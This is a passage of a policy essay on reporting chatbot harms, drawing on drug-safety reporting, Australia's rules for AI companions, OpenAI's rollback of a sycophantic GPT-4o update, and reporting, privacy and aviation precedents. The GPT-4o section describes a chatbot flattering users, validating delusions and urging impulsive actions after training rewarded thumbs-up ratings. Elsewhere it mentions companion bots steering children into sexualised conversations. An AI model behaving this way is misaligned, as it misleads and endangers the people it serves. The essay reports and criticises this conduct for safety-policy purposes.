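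These numbers are small for a very popular chatbot. If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 610 of them is about one in two million. For a companion app with 100,000 users, the harm would have to affect one user in 164, so small products could do a lot of damage before anyone saw a pattern.

The estimate assumes that all reports go to one scheme. If the three expected reports were spread evenly over four schemes, each would receive an average of 0.75 reports and have about a 4% chance of receiving three or more.

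### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A developer can change a chatbot overnight without telling anyone. If it replaced the model four times a year, reports about one fault would be divided among four versions, with the same effect as dividing them among four reporting schemes. By the time analysts noticed a pattern, the faulty model might already have been replaced.

Version labels could fix much of this. Some medicines also vary from batch to batch, and regulators ask for the batch number when someone reports a reaction to a vaccine. A chatbot could display a version code beside each answer, and its developer could publish the dates of every change, including changes to hidden instructions and safety filters. Analysts could then group reports by company, then by chatbot, then by version, much as MedDRA groups symptoms at several levels. It would also be useful evidence if complaints stopped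 when a version was withdrawn.

The lack of user numbers can also be fixed, and drug-safety reporting has a similar gap. Drug companies know how much they sell, but not how many people took the drug. According to the 2004 review, nobody can calculate rates from Yellow Card data because the numbers of patients and unreported reactions are unknown. The scheme has found many signals anyway. A chatbot's developer has better records than a drug company, since it can count the accounts that used a given model on a given day. If it published those counts by version, country and age group, outsiders could at least compare reports per million users. The rates would still be too low because of under-reporting, and comparisons would be fair only if users of each product were about equally likely to report a problem.

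A harder problem is that a chatbot answers each user differently. Twenty people who report delusions after using the same model have had twenty different conversations, whereas people who report the same drug have all taken the same chemical. Transcripts help, and in one respect they are better than anything in drug safety, because they can record the exact words the person received. But analysts would need a way to group them. MedDRA has a term for "delusion" but none for a chatbot that tells a patient to skip a dose. Each report would need one code for the harm and another for what the chatbot did. The eight kinds of risky output that Akpinar and colleagues track could be a starting point for the second code.

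Signal calculations also make a less fair comparison for chatbots than for drugs. Doctors prescribe a drug for a few conditions, so analysts can compare it with others for the same illness. People use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything and may choose a companion app because they are lonely. A high ratio for that app could reflect the people who choose it rather than any effect of the app. Comparing companion apps only with each other would help, but loneliness would still be hard to measure, and no one records why a person started using the app.

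When a patient on prescribed medicine falls ill, the doctor and pharmacist usually have a record of the drug and can consider it without being told. They have no such record of a patient's chatbot use. Hazell and Shakir's 94% under-reporting rate comes largely from professionals who had prescription records, so reporting for chatbots could easily be worse. Herbal remedies and medicines bought without a prescription may be a closer comparison, because people often take them without telling a doctor. The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about both, and a study of how often professionals report those products would be a better guide to chatbots than the figure for drugs as a whole.

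## How a report leads to a change in the product

Usually only the developer can change a chatbot, so a report has to persuade either the developer or a regulator that can compel the developer to act. In Australia, rules on AI companions came through the regulator, following reports from schools. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT within days, with no regulator involved.

### A message about Australian high schools

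On 27 June 2024, someone wrote to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, through its website. eSafety (2024) released the message with the sender's name and job blacked out, so the sender could be a teacher, a nurse or anyone else who works with schools. The sender cited "first hand reports at multiple High Schools" of pupils having sexual conversations with AI characters. Some pupils said they were addicted and spent four to five hours a day or more on the sites. The youngest were in Year 7, when most pupils are 12 or 13.

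The sender didn't name a chatbot or quote a conversation, so the message was of little use as a product report. The sender asked for advice on how to handle these disclosures and teach pupils about the risks, not for action against a company. eSafety filed the message as an enquiry of type "Other", with a reply due in a week.

Almost eight months later, on 18 February 2025, eSafety issued a public advisory, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots*. The advisory, *AI chatbots and companions*, warns of dependency, sexualised conversations and dangerous advice. It also links to guidance for educators, which is roughly what the sender had asked for. eSafety mentions "recent reports" of children using chatbots for hours a day but doesn't say who made the reports.

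In *Swimming between the digital flags* (2025), the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, later said that eSafety issued the advisory out of concern about children as young as 10, some of whom spent up to five hours a day with sexualised chatbots. She credited schools with reporting that the chatbots directed these children to engage in harmful sexual acts. According to Mi3's *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025), she said the first of these reports came from school nurses around October 2024.

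No published document shows that the June message caused the advisory. In September 2025, after she said on television that schools were reporting 10- and 11-year-olds spending up to six hours a day on AI companions, a member of the public asked for the source under freedom of information law. Staff in the communications and education branches searched their files and messages. eSafety's *Decision on your freedom of information request* (2025) lists the June message as the only document they found. The message fits her account poorly, because it arrived about four months too early and concerned high schools, not 10-year-olds.

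The nurses may have phoned or spoken to staff at meetings, leaving nothing for the search to find. The details may also have changed as people retold them. A one-page form would have preserved those details and let outsiders check how many nurses came forward, which apps they named and whether several of them described the same child.

### From the advisory to enforceable rules

In July 2024, eSafety told the online industry to draft codes to protect children from pornography, violence and other unsuitable material. The message had come only weeks earlier, but it was probably not the reason, because the codes covered everything from search engines to app stores. The drafts were due that December, but eSafety granted several extensions at the industry's request, and they arrived in February and March 2025. In April, Inman Grant told the industry that the drafts did too little about chatbots,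 according to The Guardian's *Big tech not stopping online sharing of child abuse images* (2025).

The clearest evidence that professionals influenced the rules comes from June 2025, when Inman Grant approved three of the nine codes and asked for changes to others, including stronger protections against chatbots. In the same eSafety statement, she cited "anecdotal reports from school nurses" about children as young as 10. She might have asked for the changes anyway, since she was also citing suicides overseas among teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots, but the nurses gave her local cases while she negotiated with the industry.

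She approved the other six codes in September. On 16 October, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they protected children. eSafety said a company that didn't answer could be fined up to A$825,000 a day.

The codes took full effect on 9 March 2026. A companion chatbot that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must now confirm that a user is an adult before giving access to that material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

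The enforceable rules came 620 days (just over 20 months) after the message and about 17 months after the nurses' accounts in October 2024.

eSafety also lacked a good estimate of how many children used these products until after it had approved the codes. It surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 8% had ever used an AI companion, or about 200,000 nationally. Only 4% had done so in the previous four weeks. The schools' accounts were therefore probably about a small minority of pupils, which doesn't make them less serious. A regulator that had waited for the survey would have started much later.

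### What the four companies changed

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the companies' answers. The reports counted below concerned sexual abuse material, pornography or self-harm, and the company had confirmed that each one involved a breach of its terms.

| Service | Australian children who had ever used it | Confirmed reports worldwide, July to September 2025 | Safety staff | Changes |
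|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 5,333 | 37 | Age checks in Australia; no open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 540 | 6.5 | No free access in Australia; better reporting tools |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | 47 | 0 | Left Australia |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 4 | 0 | Better detection of abuse and self-harm material; promised more age checks |

Two of the companies acted before they had to. According to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was discussing its expectations with the company and two weeks before the formal notice. Chai reported that it offered no free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect.

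Character.AI's change addresses the schools' concern most directly, but it can't be credited to Australia alone. When the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s worldwide, American families were suing it over teenagers' deaths.

The other changes may be easier to get around. Chai's subscription will stop some children who have no way to pay, but it isn't an age check. A child can get past Chub AI's block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Before it left Australia, Chub AI showed the message "Please use a VPN" to Australians who searched for some restricted characters. eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims.

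The notices also did not cover Talkie, a companion bot that teachers were worried about. Herald Sun's *Inside the ‘AI playground’* reports that teachers and experts in Victoria had seen more young people using companion bots, including Talkie. eSafety's own advisory had listed Talkie as an example, but the notices covered only four services. eSafety generally sends these notices to four companies at a time because a larger number would delay its review. In ChannelNews' *Brisbane Mother Demands AI Crackdown After 12-Year-Old Daughter Exposed To ‘Self-Harm’ Chatbots*, one mother says she reported Talkie to Google, whose app store carried it, and "heard nothing back".

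The codes don't have this gap, because they apply to companion services whether or not anyone has complained. But a week before the deadline, only nine of the 50 most popular text-based AI products had introduced age checks or announced plans for them, according to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). In May, eSafety (2026) ordered a "nudify" service, which makes fake sexual images of real people, to comply with the codes. By August, the regulator was requiring AI providers to show that they comply, with penalties of up to A$54.6 million, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*.

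Professionals can now also complain about possible breaches of a code, which eSafety invites in *Enforcement actions and outcomes*. A school nurse who heard the same story today could name the app and allege a breach instead of sending a general enquiry.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update in days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. By 29 April it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

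Public complaints prompted the withdrawal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas, and concern among AI experts and former executives. Nothing in these accounts suggests that teachers, librarians, pharmacists or clinicians played a part, though some may have complained as ordinary users.

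Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users had gone well. None of the formal tests checked for flattery.

User feedback also helped cause the fault. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Training had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which favour flattery. Written complaints worked better because they described what was wrong with the answers.

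### Why one response was faster and the other may last longer

OpenAI could act quickly because it had a previous version ready and didn't need permission to restore it. The fault was also easy to demonstrate, since anyone could type a terrible business idea into ChatGPT and post the enthusiastic reply.

The schools had no such demonstration. They saw tired or distressed pupils but usually not the conversations, and the June message didn't identify a product that anyone could test. The remedy was also harder, because Australia wanted age checks from a whole industry, most of which had none, and let the industry write the rules. That takes time even when everyone cooperates, but the extensions added at least two months.

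A report to the right company might have led to a change sooner. If the sender had named an app and its worst characters, the company could have removed those characters that day. But the pupils could have moved on to other characters or other apps.

OpenAI's withdrawal, on the other hand, fixed only one version of one product. No rule required the company to keep later models from flattering people. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new version that could behave more like "what people liked about 4o", and said OpenAI would relax many of the restrictions it had introduced to protect users' mental health. The decision was OpenAI's alone, though Altman said, perhaps correctly, that the company now had better tools for the serious cases.

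The Australian codes also bind companies that didn't exist when the schools complained. Parliament has since gone further and passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The act covers AI chatbots and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment that requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. That is very close to what the nurses described. This law may not be permanent either, since the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028.

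A professional who finds a dangerous chatbot has good reason to write to both the company, which can fix the fault within a week, and the regulator, which can stop it from coming back.

### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

Neither OpenAI nor eSafety had to tell the people who complained what it had decided. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do so. It also lets national regulators approve organisations with relevant expertise as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must handle their notices about illegal content first.

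A platform must confirm that it has received a notice, decide on it "without undue delay" and explain how to challenge the decision. The Act sets no fixed deadline, and the platform may decide to do nothing. Trusted flaggers must be independent of the platforms and publish a report at least once a year on their notices and what the platforms did about them. A flagger that sends too many inaccurate notices can lose its status.

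These annual reports can show how much material platforms removed, but not whether anyone was safer as a result. eSafety's inquiry provides one small piece of evidence about AI companions. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports came from trusted flaggers, which is eSafety's term for expert reporters in general, not only those with EU status. Specialists can evidently get reports through to a company with no safety staff. But all 47 concerned drawings, which a reviewer can judge by looking at them, whereas advice in a private conversation is harder to assess.

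The Act would need several changes before it could help the pharmacist whose customer took ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's advice:

- It would have to cover dangerous answers as well as illegal ones, because recommending ibuprofen is not a crime.
- It would have to accept some other way of locating the answer, such as a conversation code, because a private chat has no public web address.
- It would have to apply to private conversations. At present the trusted flagger rules cover platforms that spread users' material to the public, which might include a public gallery of companion characters but not what a character tells one user.
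- It would have to include more small companies, which are mostly exempt from these rules. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven staff in total.

The pharmacist couldn't become a trusted flagger, because the status is for organisations. Her professional body could apply, then check its members' cases and send them on. This would add a step, but it would let someone outside the company spot repeated complaints.

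### SaferProducts.gov in the United States

Since 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted reports of harm from consumers, health professionals, child service providers and others through its website, SaferProducts.gov. The agency must send each eligible report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable. It generally publishes the report ten business days after that, so a case can be public about three weeks after a doctor submits it. The site doesn't name the person who reported, and the manufacturer learns the name only if that person agrees.

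The manufacturer can publish a comment beside the report or object that it is inaccurate, but it doesn't have to reply. The pressure comes from a separate rule, which requires a company to tell the agency within 24 hours when it has information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Once the agency has forwarded a report, the company can hardly claim it didn't know about the problem.

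No study seems to have measured how many recalls or redesigns began with a professional's report to the site. Companies can also contest reports in court. In 2012 a federal judge barred the agency from publishing a local government agency's report that linked a baby's death to a product, after the manufacturer argued that the report was misleading. Chatbot companies would have even more room to argue, because it is hard to establish a chatbot's part in an illness.

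The site covers consumer products, and a chatbot probably doesn't count as one. If Congress extended it to chatbots, the form would need a field for a version code in place of the model or serial number. Someone would also have to remove personal details from each transcript before publication, which is much more work than checking a report about a pushchair. The site already accepts reports of a risk of injury, so a pharmacist could report dangerous advice even if she caught it in time.

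The European system guarantees a decision but gives priority only to reports from approved organisations. Any pharmacist can report to the American one, but it doesn't guarantee a decision from the manufacturer. A scheme for chatbots could combine open reporting and publication with a requirement that the developer make a decision and explain it.

### What a developer has to do with a report

At some companies, the usual response to a report would not help the pharmacist. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that when users reported images of sexual abuse, self-harm or pornography, they removed the content and banned the account responsible. This makes sense when a user set out to create the material. In the warfarin case, the chatbot gave the bad advice, so the company has to change the chatbot.

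It first has to reproduce the fault, ideally with the same version and the same stored information about the user. One attempt isn't enough. If the fault appears in a proportion p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer needs to ask the same question 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one answer in ten, and 299 times for a fault that appears in one in a hundred. A developer that tries the question three times and closes the report could easily miss a fault that affects thousands of people.

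Next, the developer has to find out who else received similar advice. It would have to look for conversations in which the chatbot recommended ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. Searching for "warfarin" would miss the cases that matter most, those in which the customer, like this one, never mentioned it. A language model can do this sorting, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, and the count would help the developer decide how urgent the problem is.

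The fix may come in two stages. Changing the chatbot's hidden instructions takes hours, while retraining takes much longer. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the model's flattery, then began restoring the previous version the next day.

The developer then has to retest, using the original question and many variations on it. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The developer should also check that the fix hasn't created a new problem, such as making the chatbot refuse to discuss painkillers at all. It should run the same tests on every later model, because an update could bring the fault back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process.

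Finally, the company should tell the pharmacist whether it reproduced the fault and, if so, when it fixed it. The reply needn't reveal anything about her customer's account. She could then ask the chatbot the question again to see whether the fix worked.

No developer seems to have published an example of a report from a teacher, librarian, pharmacist or clinician going through this whole process. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update comes closest to a full public record, but the complaints behind it came from users in general. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares the account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

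The companion companies have parts of this process. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they had retrained their safety filters after red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Nomi saved the details of worrying image requests for later tests. Chub AI made no changes in response to its testing in those three months. A company that can use its own testers' findings to improve a filter could use a pharmacist's transcript in the same way. It could do much less with the Michigan librarians' observations because they didn't identify a chatbot.

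### Why expert panels are not a substitute

Developers mostly consult professionals they have recruited. For its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, who helped write ideal answers and rated the model's replies. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Character.AI worked with outside groups ConnectSafely and the Digital Wellness Lab on its version for under-18s.

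These panels can improve a product, and they have the developer's attention, which a pharmacist writing to customer support may not. But the company chooses the experts, the conversations they see and the results it publishes. The experts usually judge a written exchange without knowing what happened to the user afterward. The company can also overrule them, as OpenAI did when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

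A developer could get more from both groups by passing professionals' reports to its panel. A pharmacist, for example, would supply the conversation and the outcome, and the panel would decide whether the answer was wrong and what a better one would have been. The developer could then publish, every quarter, how many of these reports it had received, how many of the problems it had reproduced and how many it had fixed.

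## Confidentiality, workload and who is responsible

A pharmacist who sends a developer her customer's conversation and an account of his hospital stay is sharing private medical information. Whether this is allowed depends on the reporter's profession and on who receives the report. The rules below are American.

### What each profession may disclose

Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, pharmacists and clinicians normally need a patient's written permission to give his details to an outside company. But according to HHS, the US health department, they may send those details without permission to report an adverse event to the company responsible for a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. HHS's *Is a covered entity permitted to disclose protected health information* says that a suspected link to the product is enough. FDA guidance notes that they should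 send only the minimum information the report needs.

This exception probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, which the FDA does not normally regulate. In the warfarin case, the pharmacist could tell the ibuprofen's maker about the stomach bleed without asking her customer, but she would need his written permission to send the same details to the company whose chatbot recommended the ibuprofen.

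A second exception, which looks more promising, lets professionals report to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect information about injuries, such as a state health department. HHS also counts an organisation working under contract to such a department as a public health authority. A state could therefore have its health department run a chatbot reporting scheme, or hire a university or charity to run one, without waiting for Congress to change HIPAA.

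Teachers come under FERPA, the federal law on education records, which covers the records a school keeps but not what a teacher sees or hears. For example, a teacher who overhears a pupil making threats may tell the police, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Does FERPA permit school officials to release information that they personally observed*. FERPA would not stop a teacher from repeating what a pupil told her about a chatbot, though state law or her school's rules might. A transcript the school stores from its own AI tool is more likely to count as an education record.

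The school can release such a record after removing whatever identifies the pupil. It can also share the record with anyone who needs it to protect someone in an emergency, which the Federal Register (2008) describes as an "articulable and significant threat" to a person's health or safety. The emergency exception would cover a call to a parent about a suicide plan, but probably not a report meant to protect other users next month.

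Librarians have the strictest tradition of confidentiality. The American Library Association's *Privacy* treats reference questions as confidential, for children as well as adults. It tells libraries not to share identifying details with outside companies unless the reader explicitly agrees or a law or existing contract requires it. Forty-eight states protect library records by statute, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions to similar effect.

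The statutes vary in what they cover. *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Daignault, Lim and Ferri, 2026) reports that Arkansas's law specifically mentions reference queries and database searches, while Tennessee's protects records that show who requested or obtained particular materials. States generally allow disclosure with the reader's written consent or under a court order.

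Librarians may have the least trouble with confidentiality, because they can usually report an invented citation without mentioning the reader. The developer needs the false reference and, ideally, the question that produced it. The librarian would have to be more careful if the question concerned one family's history or a crime in a small town, since the subject alone could reveal who asked.

### A report that does not name the user

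The warfarin report can also leave out the customer's identity and still be useful. The pharmacist could write:

> A man in his sixties who takes warfarin asked the chatbot which painkiller to use for a sore back. It recommended ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. He took the ibuprofen for a week and needed hospital treatment for a stomach bleed.

If the developer knew the product and version, it could ask the chatbot the same question a few hundred times and count how often it fails to ask about other medicines. The developer doesn't need the man's name, town or doctor to do this.

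The exact date is harder to leave out, because it may be the developer's only way to tell which model gave the answer. But one way to satisfy HIPAA's standard for anonymous data is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including any date connected with the patient that is more precise than the year. A version code would identify the model without identifying the patient, because thousands of users would share it.

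The full transcript is much harder to anonymise. Suppose the man also told the chatbot that he hurt his back loading drums into his brass band's van, that he retired from the fire service in the spring, and that his wife teaches at the village school. The transcript contains no names, but a neighbour would recognise him. Real conversations are often more revealing than this. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in a public collection of chatbot logs, and concluded that existing tools for detecting identifying details were limited.

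Strangers can now make such connections too. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI agents with web search on redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the agents traced six to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the project, though no single answer did. A long conversation with a chatbot could easily have the same effect.

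*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on a larger scale with 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. The five best AI configurations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of them. The study then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts that the AI systems had identified. At least one system still identified 85.3% of the sample.

Those figures probably overstate the risk to a typical patient, because everyone in the test had a public web page for the AI to find. A retired firefighter may have very little online. Replacing details with false ones roughly halved the systems' average accuracy, but it is a poor option for a safety report. If the pharmacist changed "warfarin" or the man's age to protect him, she could mislead the developer about the fault.

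Relatives and colleagues can recognise the person in a report without a web search. FERPA's definition of identifying information, reproduced by the Oregon Department of Justice (2025), includes anything that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the pupil with reasonable certainty. A developer in California might not be able to identify "a girl in the school orchestra who stopped eating in March", but her classmates might, so it matters whether a scheme publishes the reports it receives.

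The simplest solution is usually to ask the user. The developer already has the conversation, so the user could give the pharmacist a conversation code to include in her report instead of the text. From the code, the company would learn that a particular account holder had been in hospital, so she should send it only with his permission. HIPAA restricts professionals, not patients, so he could also report the harm himself with her help.

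Asking for consent won't work if the user is too ill to give it, and it is more complicated if the user is a child. In those cases, a professional should probably send a short summary at most. The scheme should also not keep transcripts longer than necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lacked the legal privilege that protects talks with a doctor or therapist, according to School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health*.

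### What compulsory child abuse reports show

Since so few professionals report drug reactions voluntarily, a legislature might consider requiring them to report chatbot harms. The best-known precedent is child abuse reporting. All US states require certain professionals, including teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse.

These laws produce many reports. American child protection agencies received about 4.365 million allegations in the year to September 2024, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). In 2023, professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies accepted for a response, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. Education staff made 21.1% of all accepted reports and medical staff made 11.2%.

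Some evidence suggests that the legal duty itself increases reporting. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* notes that reports of child sexual abuse rose almost fourfold in Western Australia after reporting became compulsory. In Canada, maltreated people born after the first such law in 1965 were more likely than older people to have had contact with child protection services. The Canadian evidence is weaker, because contact also seems to have risen in provinces that had not yet passed a law. The researchers think the law's influence spread to those provinces, but attitudes to child abuse may have been changing everywhere.

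Agencies then have to sort through the reports. In 2024 they accepted only 47.1% of the allegations and screened out the rest, about 2.3 million. They found 15.8% of the children in the accepted cases to be victims of abuse or neglect.

Some of the other 84.2% of children went through an alternative process that never decides whether abuse took place, and others were probably siblings whom nobody had alleged to be victims, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted later reports of maltreatment almost as well as a confirmed one. Still, a compulsory scheme for chatbots would need a large staff to read reports, and those staff would have no home to visit and often no transcript.

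Mandatory reporting can also stop people from seeking help. In *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed survivors in one US state who had been sexually assaulted as adolescents. Mandatory reporting had deterred 16 of 21 from seeking formal help, and would have deterred another two had they known about it. They feared losing control over what happened next and having police, parents and child protection services involved against their wishes.

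This is a small group, and the researchers found most of them through organisations that help survivors, so 16 in 21 is not a national rate. But other studies describe the same fear. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, an Australian review, found that some pregnant adolescents avoided medical care because they feared staff would report them. But it also describes children who asked the authorities to remove them from their parents' care. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of psychotherapy law, cites American studies in which people who knew about a duty to report were less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse.

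A report about a chatbot should be less frightening, because it concerns a product and needn't involve the police, but a 14-year-old may not see the difference. If she hears that teachers "have to report" what pupils say about chatbots, she may reasonably expect them to tell her parents. Most young users in the RAND survey already told nobody, so even a modest deterrent could deprive a scheme of many of the disclosures it depends on.

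### The aviation alternative

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes nearly the opposite approach. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance to land, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

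The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can voluntarily report safety problems to NASA. Its analysts read each report and may phone the sender. They then remove the sender's name and return that part of the form as a receipt. They can alert whoever can fix the problem, and they add many of the anonymized reports to a public database.

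The reporter also gets limited protection. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year, compared with about 60,000 for Yellow Card, which is open to every patient and health professional in the UK.

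That comparison may make voluntary reporting look better than it is. Pilots report their own errors partly to protect their licences, and a pharmacist who reports a chatbot gets no such benefit. The protection would be more useful to professionals who had relied on AI themselves, such as a GP who signed an AI-drafted note with the wrong dose. Some of them might come forward if they were promised that reporting an honest mistake would not lead to discipline.

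The system's independence seems more widely useful. A developer that receives a complaint about ibuprofen and warfarin may fix its own chatbot, as United warned its own pilots, while competitors' chatbots keep making the same mistake. An outside body could ask every large developer to run the test. It could also phone the reporter for missing details before removing her name, which is impossible with an anonymous web form.

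For professionals, the aviation model therefore looks better than the child abuse model. Child protection laws require reports because a child may be unable to escape someone at home, and a delay could be fatal. A chatbot reporting scheme can work even if it misses most cases. A legal duty to report makes more sense for developers, who have staff to do it. Placing the duty on them also won't stop users from confiding in a teacher.

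### How much work it would be

Librarians are already spending time on invented references. They can't immediately dismiss a strange request, because the reader may have misremembered a real title. A librarian at the Library of Virginia recalls a reader who asked for "Chicago in Black and White" and turned out to want *The Devil in the White City*. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* reports that some readers also refuse to believe that a record doesn't exist, which presumably makes the conversation longer. The Library of Virginia's Sarah Falls told Vergano that her staff would probably have to limit the time they spend verifying information.

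Nobody seems to have published an average time for these searches, but a rough example shows how much work reporting might add. Suppose a library receives 100 emailed questions a week, five contain an invented reference, and each invented reference takes 45 minutes to investigate, for a total of 3 hours 45 minutes. The FDA's voluntary form for reporting drug reactions is officially estimated to take about 40 minutes, including the time to gather the information. A report that long for each invented reference would add 3 hours 20 minutes, nearly doubling the work, while a five-minute form would add 25 minutes.

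For clinicians, asking about chatbots could take much longer than reporting them. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, and spends one minute asking each of them would use

25 × 220 × 1 minute = 5,500 minutes ≈ 92 hours a year.

Ten reports at 40 minutes each would take less than seven hours. The doctor could cut the 92 hours to about nine by asking only one patient in ten, such as those with a first episode of psychosis, an unexplained poisoning or a treatment that has stopped working. This would miss some harms, but a doctor is more likely to keep up a habit that takes two or three minutes a day.

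Teachers can ask a whole class at once how students use AI. Fernando Aragon, who teaches at two colleges in Georgia, told School Library Journal that he sets aside time for this. He heard about Character.AI this way shortly after its launch. A student is unlikely to disclose suicidal thoughts in a class discussion, but the teacher can learn which products to watch for.

### Payment, training and unequal access

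Unpaid reporting tends to come last in a busy day. A fee for each report would reward quantity, so it would be better to pay a group of schools, libraries, pharmacies and clinics for a few hours of staff time each month. A levy on large developers could fund this. The money should go through a public body, because a pharmacist who depends on a developer for part of her income may hesitate to criticise its product.

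Staff would need training as well. Daignault and colleagues write that library workers generally lack the technical knowledge to use AI ethically, and that no continuing education requirement fills the gap. Reporters need to know how to find the version, what to leave out of a transcript and how to ask a user about a chatbot without sounding disapproving, but they don't need to understand how a language model works. The training could probably fit into an hour or two, with regular refreshers.

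Access to professionals is a harder problem. School Library Journal cites a Stanford study that found only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in each of two towns, and 80% of those harmed in the first town see a professional, compared with 40% in the second. All else being equal, the first town will produce twice as many reports. An analyst who saw only the reports would think the first town's residents were in greater danger.

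Differences in how agencies count can distort the figures even more. Child Welfare Monitor reports that in 2024, Hawaii recorded 19.2 child protection allegations per 1,000 children and Vermont recorded 169.1. Vermont's rate is higher partly because its hotline also takes calls about truancy and juvenile delinquency.

A chatbot scheme could reduce the bias by placing more of its paid sites, including public libraries, in areas with few clinicians. Accepting reports from users and their relatives would also help, because professionals hear least about people who lack access to them.

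### The dispute over responsibility

Even if a scheme had short forms, paid staff and good privacy rules, some people would object that teachers and pharmacists shouldn't have to do this work.

CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion article on the website of a Canadian internet law clinic, calls parents and educators "the first line of behavioural governance". It recommends that they teach children how chatbots flatter and simulate empathy, and watch for falling grades, withdrawal from friends and a growing preference for chatbots over people. The reasoning is that they know the child and are there every day, while the developer is not.

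According to the article, developers are responsible too, and should provide age checks that children can't easily evade and direct connections to human help in a crisis. Legislators should make such standards binding. The article compares this shared duty to car safety, where governments require seat belts, manufacturers install them, and parents and teachers show children how to use them.

The seat belt comparison is fair for teaching but works less well for supervision. A seat belt does the same thing for every child and a parent can see whether it is fastened, whereas a teacher can't see what a chatbot writes to a pupil at midnight, and it may write something different the next day.

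Opponents argue that calling these people a line of protection shifts the developer's duty onto them. Teachers and parents did not design the chatbot, don't share in its profits and can't change it. If a company relies on them to catch problems, it has less reason to fix the product before release, and when something goes wrong it can blame the school for not noticing.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside.

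One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that the automation had also left them few chances to maintain the skills they needed. "Pilot error" is therefore an incomplete explanation of the crash.

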